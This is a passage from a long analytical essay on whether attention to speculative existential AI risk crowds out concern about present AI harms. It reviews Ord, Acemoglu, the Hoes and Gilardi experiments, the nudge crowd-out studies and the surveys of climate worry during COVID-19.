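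Critics of worrying about X have a tractability argument of their own. In *The right way to worry*, a 2021 review of Ord's book for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu argues that people can address the harms AI is already causing because, unlike existential risks, they are "tangible and easy to recognize". This helps, since people can see whether a remedy is working. But a visible problem, such as traffic congestion in a large city, may still be very hard to solve.

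One of Alexander's readers raised a related difficulty with dealing with Y first. Workers will lose jobs to automation for as long as automation exists, so nobody will ever be able to call that problem solved and move on to superintelligence. A better time to turn to X is when the next pound would do more good there, even if Y is far from solved.

### When nobody knows the odds

The value of work on X depends on how likely X is, and speculative harms have no past frequencies from which to estimate that likelihood. Ord told Andy Fitch of the Los Angeles Review of Books that measuring a 1 percent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, with ten or so failures. Nobody can run such trials for an existential catastrophe, so he uses what he calls evidential probabilities, which are judgements based on the best available evidence.

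A long record of survival is evidence that some risks are low. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is below about one in 2,000 a century. But that reasoning works only for dangers that have been present all along. Technologies that nobody has built have no record, and nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, there would still have been a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for all eighty years, so the fact that none has happened is little help in judging whether the annual risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

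So a lack of frequency data doesn't make a low probability more likely than a high one, and it doesn't support any particular high one either. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. He bases the AI figure on about a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future. An informed person could dispute either estimate. The review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that with a more sceptical approach to unprecedented events, the total risk might be one in 1,000 instead of one in six.

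That is a 167-fold difference, which can outweigh everything else in the model. If the benefit of work on X is proportional to X's probability, dividing the probability by 167 reduces X's best share in the example with diminishing returns from 20 percent to less than a thousandth of 1 percent. Someone who accepts the sceptical figure can therefore say "instead of" and be right for practical purposes. Acemoglu seems to reason this way in his review. He judges that superintelligence is unlikely to emerge soon and even less likely to destroy civilisation, though he gives no numbers.

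If someone thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, her own probability is their average, about one in twelve. That is about half of Ord's figure and many times the sceptics'. She would have to be very confident that the sceptics are right to act as though the risk were negligible.

This kind of averaging is harder to accept when it favors a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The Notre Dame reviewer supposes that preserving humanity's long-term potential is billions of times better than saving 100 people, and offers a choice between saving the 100 for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving that potential. If the potential is worth five billion times as much, the gamble has five times the expected value. Many people would understandably still save the 100, but the reviewer argues that they can't justify this without giving up at least one seemingly innocuous principle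 about comparing gambles. Philosophers have not settled which choice is right.

If the case for X depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical stake, it uses a method that many careful people reject. But their objection doesn't apply to every large danger. If a risk is one in ten, a government that could halve it would reduce the probability by five percentage points. The objection is more serious for a single donor, whose gift might change the probability by less than one in a billion.

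### Lead time and irreversibility

People who think a danger is decades away often conclude that preparing for it can wait. Several of Alexander's readers said this about superintelligence, and one asked why anyone needed to spend twenty years preparing for something twenty years away.

Whether work on a future danger can wait depends on how long the remedy takes. Suppose the remedy takes twenty years and the danger is equally likely to arrive in any year between ten and fifty years from now. Work that starts today has a 75 percent chance of being ready in time, but a ten-year delay reduces that to 50 percent. If the remedy took only one year, people could wait ten years and still almost certainly be ready.

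Knowing when the danger will arrive would help, but even the people closest to a technology can be badly wrong about that. According to Wiblin and colleagues' notes on Ord's book, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was overseeing the first reactor four years later. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was at least fifty years off, two years before he achieved it. But these cases are hand-picked, and anyone could make an equally striking list of inventions that experts expected decades ago and are still waiting for, so the cases justify a wide range of dates rather than an early one.

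People who prepare for a technology before they know what it will look like may prepare for the wrong version of it. Ord accepts this about laws. His book's list of things not to do, as transcribed in the blog post *The precipice* (2023), includes regulating prematurely, on the grounds that people know very little about how to regulate well. That suggests starting with research and training, which stay useful if the details change, and leaving the rules until later.

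Irreversibility can also favour X. Societies mostly learn by trial and error. When a bridge falls, engineers find out why and build the next one better. Ord's point to Fitch was that nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that ends everything. A director who underspends on flu this winter will see the results and can spend more next year, though that won't help the people who died. She can't do the same with a danger that permits no second attempt. So when the estimates for X and Y are close, there is a case for prioritising the harm that can't be reversed.

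That reasoning applies to any permanent harm, speculative or not, and some present harms may be permanent. Acemoglu argues in his review that AI is already damaging democratic politics, which is the main way a society restrains its elites. If he is right, the damage could remove the means of repairing it. Precautions can be irreversible as well. Ord acknowledged to Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and diminish humanity's prospects in another way. The Notre Dame reviewer adds that survival doesn't keep every option open either, because people who avoid extinction might be permanently trapped in a terrible society.

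### Alexander's six sentences

The model so far has mostly relied on the assumption that X and Y compete. Alexander tests that assumption with six sentences in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*

| Instead of worrying about… | …worry about | Alexander's explanation of why it sounds false |
|---|---|---|
| Police brutality | Police faking evidence | Natural allies, since both show that the police do wrong |
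| Republican obstruction in Congress | New COVID variants in poor countries | Unrelated, and people can worry about both |
| Nuclear war | Ethiopia's civil war | Possible in theory, but nobody would say it |
| Pandemic preparedness | People dying now of ordinary diseases such as pneumonia | The same |
| Drug companies' lobbying | Fossil fuel companies' lobbying | Weaker allies, and it would invite a charge of whataboutism |
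| Racism against black Americans | Racism against Uyghurs | The same |

The third and fourth sentences are closest to the AI dispute, since each contrasts a large, uncertain danger with a smaller, present one. He also tried a seventh, which urged people to worry about climate change instead of sports and fashion. It sounded less odd to him, but he still rarely heard it. He thought this was because attacking people's other interests is a poor way to win them over.

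He then proposed a model in which two topics can be substitutes or complements. The more closely related they are, the more likely they are to be one or the other, but it is hard to tell which, or how strong the effect is. He joked that by Acemoglu's logic, near-term and long-term AI risk were the only two substitutes in the whole intellectual universe.

Alexander's readers found plenty of other examples, many of which make sense once it is clear which resource is scarce. Even unrelated bills are substitutes when they compete for legislative floor time. One reader also defended the sentence about police brutality and faked evidence. He argued that police abuses get plenty of attention but the political capital to act on them is limited, and that campaigners need to agree on one reform because police unions will fight any they propose. On that view, brutality and faked evidence are complements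 when people are forming an opinion of the police and substitutes when a legislature is deciding what to pass. Alexander's model doesn't allow for this, because it gives each pair of topics a single relationship.

Strange-sounding warnings may use up public credibility, which works differently from a budget. A failed warning about X makes the next warning less persuasive, so each hour spent campaigning on Y achieves less. In the model, this is a negative joint benefit, which lowers X's best share. But if a warning that people mocked turns out to be right, people are more receptive to the next one.

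Some topics already take up most of the attention available. One reader reminded Alexander that he had once urged people to care about malaria instead of protesting against police shootings, and suggested that such advice is reasonable when the first topic takes a large share of the total. Because of diminishing returns, the thousandth article on a subject adds little, so vX is low, and cutting back can free a lot of space for something else. The reader thought that police shootings met this condition in 2021 and that long-term AI risk didn't. Such judgments need rechecking whenever the news changes.

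Redirection also makes sense when work on X achieves almost nothing. A reader mentioned transport authorities that disinfected trains during the pandemic when they could have improved ventilation. If disinfecting barely reduces infection, vX is close to zero and even a low recovery rate justifies the switch.

### How concerns come to help each other

Alexander's police example depends on the two campaigns sharing allies, since people who come to distrust the police over brutality are more likely to listen to a complaint about evidence. This works only while supporters see the causes as on the same side. One reader argued that political sides matter more than similarity of subject, so two campaigns to rein in big companies will help each other even if one concerns medicines and the other oil.

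Two concerns can also share a remedy. Factories that make flu vaccines every winter can switch to a pandemic strain. Another reader made a similar case for computer security, which stops ordinary crime now and would also obstruct many of the ways a hostile AI might do serious damage. Whether a remedy is shared depends on the details. A flu vaccine doesn't protect against a coronavirus, but the factory that makes it might be able to produce a vaccine that does.

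Strengthening shared institutions is a slower route. A society with competent regulators, working courts and tolerable relations with its neighbours is better placed to deal with almost any danger, including ones nobody has thought of. Acemoglu and Ord agree on this to a surprising extent. Acemoglu writes that a technology industry bent on automation, manipulation and surveillance is a poor foundation for addressing longer-term risks. Ord told Fitch about "risk factors", which may not destroy humanity's prospects themselves but make it more likely that other disasters will. Mass unemployment is one, because desperate countries may adopt extreme policies. Climate change is another, because decades of quarrelling over it would leave countries less able to handle anything else. His largest example is war between great powers, and he thinks ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the century's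 existential risk.

Finally, Y can provide evidence that X is credible. The Notre Dame reviewer hoped that COVID-19 would serve as a "warning shot" for worse pandemics. People can see from a small failure how a large one could happen, and investigators can study it. But a small failure may mislead people if they prepare for a repeat of it and the next disaster is different.

These mechanisms often work in only one direction, and the direction greatly affects how resources should be split. In the earlier example, where the benefit is √x + 2√y, suppose work on Y also reduces X enough to add another √y. X's best share then falls from 20 percent to 10. If work on X instead helps with Y and adds another √x, X's share rises to 50 percent. Ord's risk factors are mostly cases where work on Y helps with X, so someone whose only aim is to prevent existential catastrophe has a reason to spend some money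 on unemployment and diplomacy. Calling the two concerns complements is therefore not enough to rebut a redirection argument unless one also says which helps the other.

### Existential risk above everything else

People who worry about X can make the opposite mistake, and Acemoglu accuses Ord of it. In his review, he says Ord's position amounts to a lexicographic ordering, in which even a tiny gain on the top criterion outweighs any loss on the others. If reducing existential risk is the top criterion, people must minimise that risk whatever harm this causes. On Acemoglu's reading, Ord would have to favour enslaving most of humanity for several centuries if doing so would greatly reduce the chance of extinction.

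In terms of the model, Acemoglu accuses Ord of making vX infinite. The whole budget would then go to X until no further reduction in risk was possible, regardless of diminishing returns or the size of Y.

Some of Ord's language invites this reading. *The Precipice* calls safeguarding humanity's future "the defining challenge of our time", and The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that it "could well be our most important duty". He also writes that achieving safety is the task of our time and that the rest can wait. In context, "the rest" means working out which long-term future would be best, but a reader could easily take it to mean poverty and disease. Still, none of these statements gives existential risk absolute priority. Even our most important duty can give way to several lesser ones, as a parent's duty to a child can when a stranger is drowning. The Notre Dame reviewer,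 who disagreed with parts of the book, reads it as claiming that reducing the risk should be "a major global priority" and deserves more than its present small share of resources. The book's own list of things not to do includes being fanatical, and says that safeguarding the future is not humanity's only priority.

Ord would probably also object to the slavery example, because he counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. The slavery in Acemoglu's version lasts only a few centuries, so it doesn't meet that definition. But a regime able to enslave most of humanity for that long might well never end, and the plan could then cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

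His fuller answer is in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin about the harm people do by going all-in on one goal. Ord says that in a choice between saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives, the important thing is not to choose the first, because the other two are nearly the same. Getting from most of the good to all of it usually means using options that people had rejected because they did so much damage to other things. Someone who takes up running gets fitter and happier, but if he cares about nothing except his times, he may sacrifice his career and relationships to cut the last few seconds. Ord adds that nobody can be certain which moral theory is correct, so people should avoid actions that most other theories condemn. Even someone who is certain has a reason to compromise, because people with different values achieve more by making deals.

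This is a good answer to the charge of fanaticism, but it doesn't address much of Acemoglu's complaint about priorities. Diminishing returns ensure that Y gets something, as they did for X earlier, but not that it gets much. If equal spending did ten times as much good on X as on Y, X's best share of the budget would be 99 percent. Anyone who counts trillions of possible future lives will get a ratio far above ten unless the probabilities are minute. Ord's recommendations are therefore moderate mostly because he is uncertain about ethics and wants to cooperate. Someone who shared his estimates but neither of those traits would have little reason to stop where he does. In the review, Acemoglu asks for less than he did in The Washington Post. He wants public debate to focus "much more" on present problems, but says people should not dismiss speculative risks out of hand.

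## Experiments on whether one worry weakens another

Acemoglu's advice to talk less about superintelligence makes the most sense if such talk weakens concern about jobs and surveillance. An experiment can partly test whether it does.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments online with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in June for Study 3. They preregistered all three studies, filing their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

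They randomly assigned participants to four main groups. Three of the groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the subject, and not the writing style, would differ between groups.

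Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it occurred.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be basing their answers partly on how bad the outcome would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

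### What the headlines about catastrophe did

The table gives the difference between people who read about catastrophe and people who read nothing. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference that large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of effects tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so without the adjustment three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance even if all were false.

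| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
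| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and didn't consistently lower any rating of immediate harms. Six of the seven differences for immediate harms are positive, but only one, in Study 1, is statistically reliable.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates how clearly the results show that warnings of catastrophe increase concern about immediate harms. The increase in Study 1 was solid, but the one in Study 3 could be due to chance, given the number of tests. It may also have little to do with catastrophe, since the comparison group read nothing and any five alarming stories about AI might have had the same effect.

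The one negative result came in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold for significance. They may have cared less about those harms, or they may have used the scale differently. Someone who has just read about extinction might rate biased hiring software a 6 instead of a 7 without caring less about it. The drop didn't recur in Study 3, which was larger and had people rate every statement instead of one per category. But Study 3 had no British participants, so a national difference could also explain the change.

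Judging roughly from the P values in Study 3, its results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.1 points in the capability rating for immediate harms, or about 0.2 in likelihood or impact, all on ten-point scales. Those limits are small, but the headlines raised the capability rating for catastrophe by only 0.31 points, so a fall of 0.1 would still mean a crowd-out rate of about a third. The experiment makes large crowd-out unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest amount.

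### Which risks people rated higher

Hoes and Gilardi's other main finding is that people were more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents were "much more worried about present risks".

The ratings support a narrower claim. In Study 3, people thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than present harms and thought those risks were less likely, but they rated the impact of both about equally. None of the three questions was about how worried they were. Someone can think a house fire is much less likely than a burst pipe and still be very worried about the fire.

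The experiments also provide little evidence on the opposite effect, whether reading about immediate harms makes people take catastrophe less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi plot the ratings of the group that read about immediate harms, but the article's text gives no estimate of this effect. Their data are public, so anyone can calculate it. A commenter on the *Worries About AI* essay pointed out that there is no strong reason to expect the two effects to match.

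### What ratings leave out

Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a legislator with one free afternoon or a donor with £100 has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which do force a choice, in the first two studies, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

The headlines also added to what people would otherwise have read, so nobody in the catastrophe group missed a story about biased software because of them. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the space of a story about bias, and readers who never hear about bias would be less concerned about it. The experiments could not detect this effect, or any effect that builds up over months of coverage.

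The experiments also did not involve the people who set agendas. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has given up the distraction argument, separates its effect on individual opinion from its effect on the coalitions that influence policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots as people, makes a similar distinction. It calls the distraction question contested and says that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since a regulator can neglect a problem that the public still cares about.

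A forced-allocation experiment would come closer to measuring crowd-out. Each participant would divide £10 among research on AI catastrophe, legal help for people harmed by biased software, and malaria nets. If people who had just read about catastrophe gave £1 more to the research than people who hadn't, and 80p of that came from malaria nets and 20p from legal help, the crowd-out rate for present AI harms would be 20 percent. The design needs the malaria nets because, with only the two AI causes, every extra pound for one would come from the other, and the rate would be 100 percent whatever people thought.

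A repeated-exposure experiment could also measure whether concern about present harms recovers when people stop seeing stories about catastrophe. For two months, researchers could replace part of some people's daily news with such stories, then stop for half of them. If concern about present harms rose in that half, that would be evidence for the advice to stop talking about X. A single session can't provide this evidence because it is too short for people to stop worrying.

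### When a mild remedy weakens support for a strong one

Some experiments have found crowd-out, and the best-known ones are about remedies. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler complained in a blog post that the only reference anyone gave for such an effect was a newspaper article by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, two of Loewenstein's colleagues, David Hagmann and Emily Ho, read the complaint and decided the question needed an experiment.

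Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein published six experiments in Nature Climate Change in 2019. The strong remedy for climate change was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open. Under this nudge, power companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless the households opted out.

In the first experiment, 201 Americans imagined that they were policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent of them passed it. The other half could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In that group, 55 percent chose the tax and 77 percent chose the nudge, so the tax lost about two supporters for every ten the nudge gained.

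The result was less clear in a direct replication with more people, where support for the tax fell from 72 percent to 63 percent, a drop that could just about be chance. But the effect was well established when the environmental experiments were combined. It also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76 percent when the graduates considered it first and 59 percent when they considered the nudge first.

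Three further results help to explain the effect:

- **An unrelated nudge did nothing.** In one experiment, a green energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45 percent to 26. A nudge to save for retirement left it at 44.
- **The tax didn't crowd out the nudge.** Support for the green nudge averaged 86 percent in another experiment, whether people considered it before the tax, after it or at the same time.
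- **Information removed the effect.** When people learned how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax was 72 percent, compared with 60 percent without that information. Telling them that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked about as well.

If people had a fixed amount of support for new policies, the retirement nudge should have reduced their support for the tax. It didn't, so a better explanation is that people wanted something done about the climate, disliked the cost of the tax, and took the climate nudge as a reason to avoid it.

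Rival worries don't usually work like that, because a second danger doesn't make it less necessary to deal with the first. A remedy makes another remedy for the same problem less necessary, or seems to, as a bucket under a leak makes it easier to put off calling the roofer. But someone who learns that the wiring is faulty as well as the roof will probably think worse of the whole house, which is how participants in Study 1 reacted to AI.

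People may hear about a danger together with a remedy for it. Suppose AI companies promise voluntary tests to prevent a catastrophe. Voters might conclude that someone has AI under control and become less interested in a law against biased hiring software, even though the tests would do nothing about bias. In that case the promise would have distracted them, not the fear. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling one group about the danger alone and another about both the danger and the promise, then asking both groups about the law. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines to test only the effect of the fear.

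### Later tests of crowd-out

In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) extended the argument from nudges to behavioural science as a whole. They urged researchers who try to change individuals' behaviour to consider how their work affects the chances of changing the system.

Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, in *Costly Distractions*, then proposed that the two approaches compete for limited attention. They ran five experiments on climate, personal finance and health. Compared with people who had seen a set of systemic remedies, those who had seen individual ones came up with more individual remedies of their own, held individuals more responsible and rated systemic policies as less effective. This is closer to the distraction claim about AI because it involves a shift in attention, but the two approaches still address the same problem.

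Other researchers have not found the effect. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia different mixtures of climate policies. In their second experiment, they tried to make crowd-out as likely as possible by showing some people only individual measures and limiting all the measures to energy. Support for systemic policies was about the same in every group, as were views on the government's responsibility.

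The first experiment had about 100 people per group in each country, so it could easily have missed an effect of the average size Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein reported. The second, with about 200 per group, had a good chance of detecting it. But its participants rated how effective the measures were, whereas the Americans in 2019 decided which to pass. A cheap alternative is more useful to someone who wants to avoid a tax when there is a decision to make. The Australian and Iranian results therefore count more against the idea that merely hearing about individual action distracts people than against the original finding.

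Ghasemi and colleagues suggest two other explanations for the difference. Participants in the *Costly Distractions* experiments had to invent policies before answering the later questions, which may have kept their attention on whatever they had just seen. Americans may also be more inclined to zero-sum thinking than Australians or Iranians.

The other studies they review have mixed results. In a Japanese experiment, people who completed a checklist of their energy-saving habits became less supportive of raising carbon taxes. Another team found that recalling past environmental actions reduced support for a carbon tax at first, but that the effect disappeared and even reversed when people reflected on how those actions fitted their values. Crowd-out seems to depend on whether the experiment encourages people to think "I've done my bit", which gives them a reason to stop, or "I'm someone who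 cares about this", which gives them a reason to go on. No single rate will therefore hold for every pair of remedies, let alone every pair of worries.

### Which messages move people to act

Even if fear of catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about present harms, campaigners still have to decide which to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

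The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers could then score every message by how often people picked it as most or least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes respondents choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require.

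The jobs theme scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second-lowest in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people are mobilised by concrete, immediate risks rather than abstract ones.

Their ranking doesn't fit that contrast neatly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic danger, did better than messages about inequality or mental health, which are closer to daily life. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health score. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people picked its messages as best as often as worst.

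The scores are relative, so all six themes might move people to act, including the one in last place, or none might. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a representative. The team's focus groups give a reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

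Most importantly, the test doesn't measure whether worry about one harm reduces worry about another. Every respondent saw messages from a mixture of themes, and the scoring lets one theme rise only if others fall. A campaigner could use the results to choose which leaflet to print, but not to predict whether a leaflet about extinction would make readers care less about jobs.

The four researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, two at the Seismic Foundation, one at Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations. They have an interest in finding a message that works, and they openly want a public movement for AI regulation. But they consider extinction a real danger, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

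They admit that this may not happen. Legislators could respond with content warnings or age limits for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's experiments give reason to take that possibility seriously, since age limits, like the green energy nudge, are cheap and popular. If voters took them as a sign that the problem was being dealt with, a campaign about present harms could weaken support for the stricter rules its organisers wanted.

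## Surveys and news records when a new concern arrives

A pandemic can fill the news for a year, far longer than the few minutes an experiment with headlines takes. If people have a limited capacity for worry, a crisis that large should push their older worries aside, and the effect should be visible when comparing surveys from before and after it.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, set out this hypothesis, the finite pool of worry, while explaining why global warming alarmed so few people. She argued mainly that emotion moves people to act more than statistics do, and that few people had yet felt any serious effect of warming. She warned that the obvious remedy, making warming more frightening, might have a drawback. Citing a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer, she wrote that concern about other risks falls as worry about one risk rises,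 "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She advised climate scientists to consider all the dangers they wanted the public to keep in mind.

### The Argentine farmers

Weber's main evidence about the climate came from a small study of farmers in the Argentine Pampas, which Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) describe in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*. In 2002 the researchers gave the farmers maps of two imaginary farms, each with six lots, and asked what they would plant in each lot the following season. The farmers also rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics (including its effect on taxes), the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices at harvest.

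The researchers then gave the farmers a seasonal forecast of La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that meant poor growing conditions, and had them repeat the exercise. The farmers now worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing in Argentine politics had changed in between. In both rounds, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

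This is weak evidence for a general law. Between 15 and 27 people answered each questionnaire. With 24 people, a correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true value from about −0.75 to −0.12. Every farmer saw the forecast, so there was no control group to show whether worry about politics would have dropped anyway when people answered the same question again. The correlations also have a simpler explanation. A farmer whose land floods will worry about rain, and one with a large tax bill will worry about the government, even if neither is near the limit of how much he can worry.

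The forecast also made no major difference to what the farmers planted. Most kept to the crop rotation their farmers' association recommended, although Hansen and colleagues found that changes in perceived risk went with some changes in production decisions.

Weber described another limit, the single action bias. People who are worried about a danger often take one step against it and then stop, even when several steps would protect them better. Farmers who feared global warming in the early 1990s might irrigate, fix their crop prices in advance or lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one of these. People can stop early even when there is no second danger to worry about, as with the green energy nudge that reduced support for a carbon tax.

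### What the hypothesis predicts

If the pool of worry is finite, even unrelated worries should fall when a new one rises sharply, and they should return when the new danger recedes.

If a new worry reduces older ones, the drop in each depends on how many share the loss. Suppose a person's worries add up to a fixed total and a new one takes four points of it. If she has twenty others and they fall equally, each drops by only a fifth of a point. So even if worry is limited, a new concern could reduce any particular older one very little, and a survey would need many respondents to detect the drop.

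If old worries don't fall when a new one arrives, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that the pool wasn't full. The best test is therefore a crisis so large that it should fill the pool if anything can.

### Concern about climate change during COVID-19

COVID-19 was such a crisis. By spring 2020 much of the world was in lockdown. Climate change did not cause the pandemic, and it was about as dangerous in June 2020 as it had been a year earlier.

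The pandemic tests the distraction claim in reverse, because the new danger was immediate and the one it might have displaced, climate change, was slower and more distant. An immediate danger should displace other worries more easily than a speculative one does. So if even COVID-19 failed to reduce worry about the climate, it is harder to believe that talk of superintelligence makes people care less about their jobs.

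Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, had surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019. They went back to the same people in June 2020, after three months of lockdown, and 1,858 of them answered again. Returning to the same people matters because a change in the average can't then come from having asked a different set of people. The main results were:

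| Belief | Change from 2019 to 2020 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is serious for "you and your family" | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| I am convinced climate change is happening | +0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claims that humans are changing the climate are exaggerated | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| The evidence for climate change is unreliable | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Climate change is just a natural fluctuation | −0.11 | 0.07 |
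| The media is often too alarmist about it | −0.05 (could be chance) | 0.03 |

The effect size is the change divided by the spread of people's answers, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.10 as less than small. The only sign of crowd-out is in the top row, where people thought climate change was slightly less serious for their own families. There was no reliable change in answers to three other questions about how serious it was. People became slightly less sceptical about whether climate change was real.

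The sample was large enough to detect a small drop spread across many worries. The figures in the top row imply a margin of error of roughly 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so if the pandemic had lowered each of twenty worries by 0.2 points, the survey should have detected it.

Evensen and colleagues also asked which was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent climate change. For the world, 33 percent chose COVID-19 and 55 percent climate change. This result is weaker evidence about worry than it looks, because people could easily have expected the pandemic to end while still being more frightened of it than of climate change that month.

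The survey's main weakness is that it had no question about how worried people felt. Someone can still believe that climate change is real and serious without worrying much about it, and Evensen and colleagues recommend that future surveys measure feeling more directly. About a third of the original respondents also dropped out, and they may have been the people whose interest had faded.

Other events during those fourteen months, such as school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests, Australian wildfires and the government's legal commitment to net-zero emissions by 2050, might have raised concern and hidden a fall. Evensen and colleagues checked whether people who had heard about events like these changed their views more than people who hadn't, and found no significant relationship. This makes a hidden fall somewhat less likely, but it doesn't rule out a general change of mood that also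 reached people who had missed the news.

The researchers suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. That is a reasonable guess, but if it is right, the result may not apply to newer concerns that people have had less time to form a view on.

### When one worry raises another

Sisco and colleagues measured worry itself, along with attention, in the United States, Italy and China. Weber, who had set out the hypothesis, co-wrote the study, which provides some of the best evidence against it. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), a conference poster by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues from an early stage of the work, reports about 15,000 survey responses from people followed between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American survey in April 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

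Sisco and colleagues found the same split between attention and worry for terrorism. When COVID-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to terrorism, as they did to the climate, but worried more about both. When a person's worry about the virus rose, their worry about the climate also tended to be higher. Because this compares people with themselves, it can't be due to some people being more anxious in general.

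One explanation is that reading about one danger, such as crowded intensive care wards, puts people in a bad mood that makes other dangers seem more alarming. This effect could also hide a real limit on how much people can worry. If the pandemic made people more anxious in general but left them less room to worry about the climate, the two effects would offset each other, and a survey would measure only the net change. The net change is still what matters to someone deciding what to tell the public, and worry about the climate did not fall.

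Other surveys had similar results. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), a working paper on Germany, found more concern about the climate and environment for at least part of the pandemic. The increase was mainly in how strongly people felt, and there is less evidence that more people became concerned. Evensen and colleagues also cite a smaller British survey in which the perceived urgency of climate change and support for policies against it rose between May 2019 and May 2020.

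### What people posted

Social media records look very different. Evensen and colleagues also searched about 124 million location-tagged tweets from people in the United Kingdom. From March 2019 to February 2020, 0.145 percent contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, only 0.064 percent did, while 1.511 percent contained "covid".

"Climate" lost 0.081 percentage points while "covid" gained about 1.5, a crowd-out rate of roughly 5 percent if the pandemic caused the whole loss. The loss was more than half of climate's share of the conversation. Even a low crowd-out rate can greatly shrink a small topic's share when the new topic is much larger.

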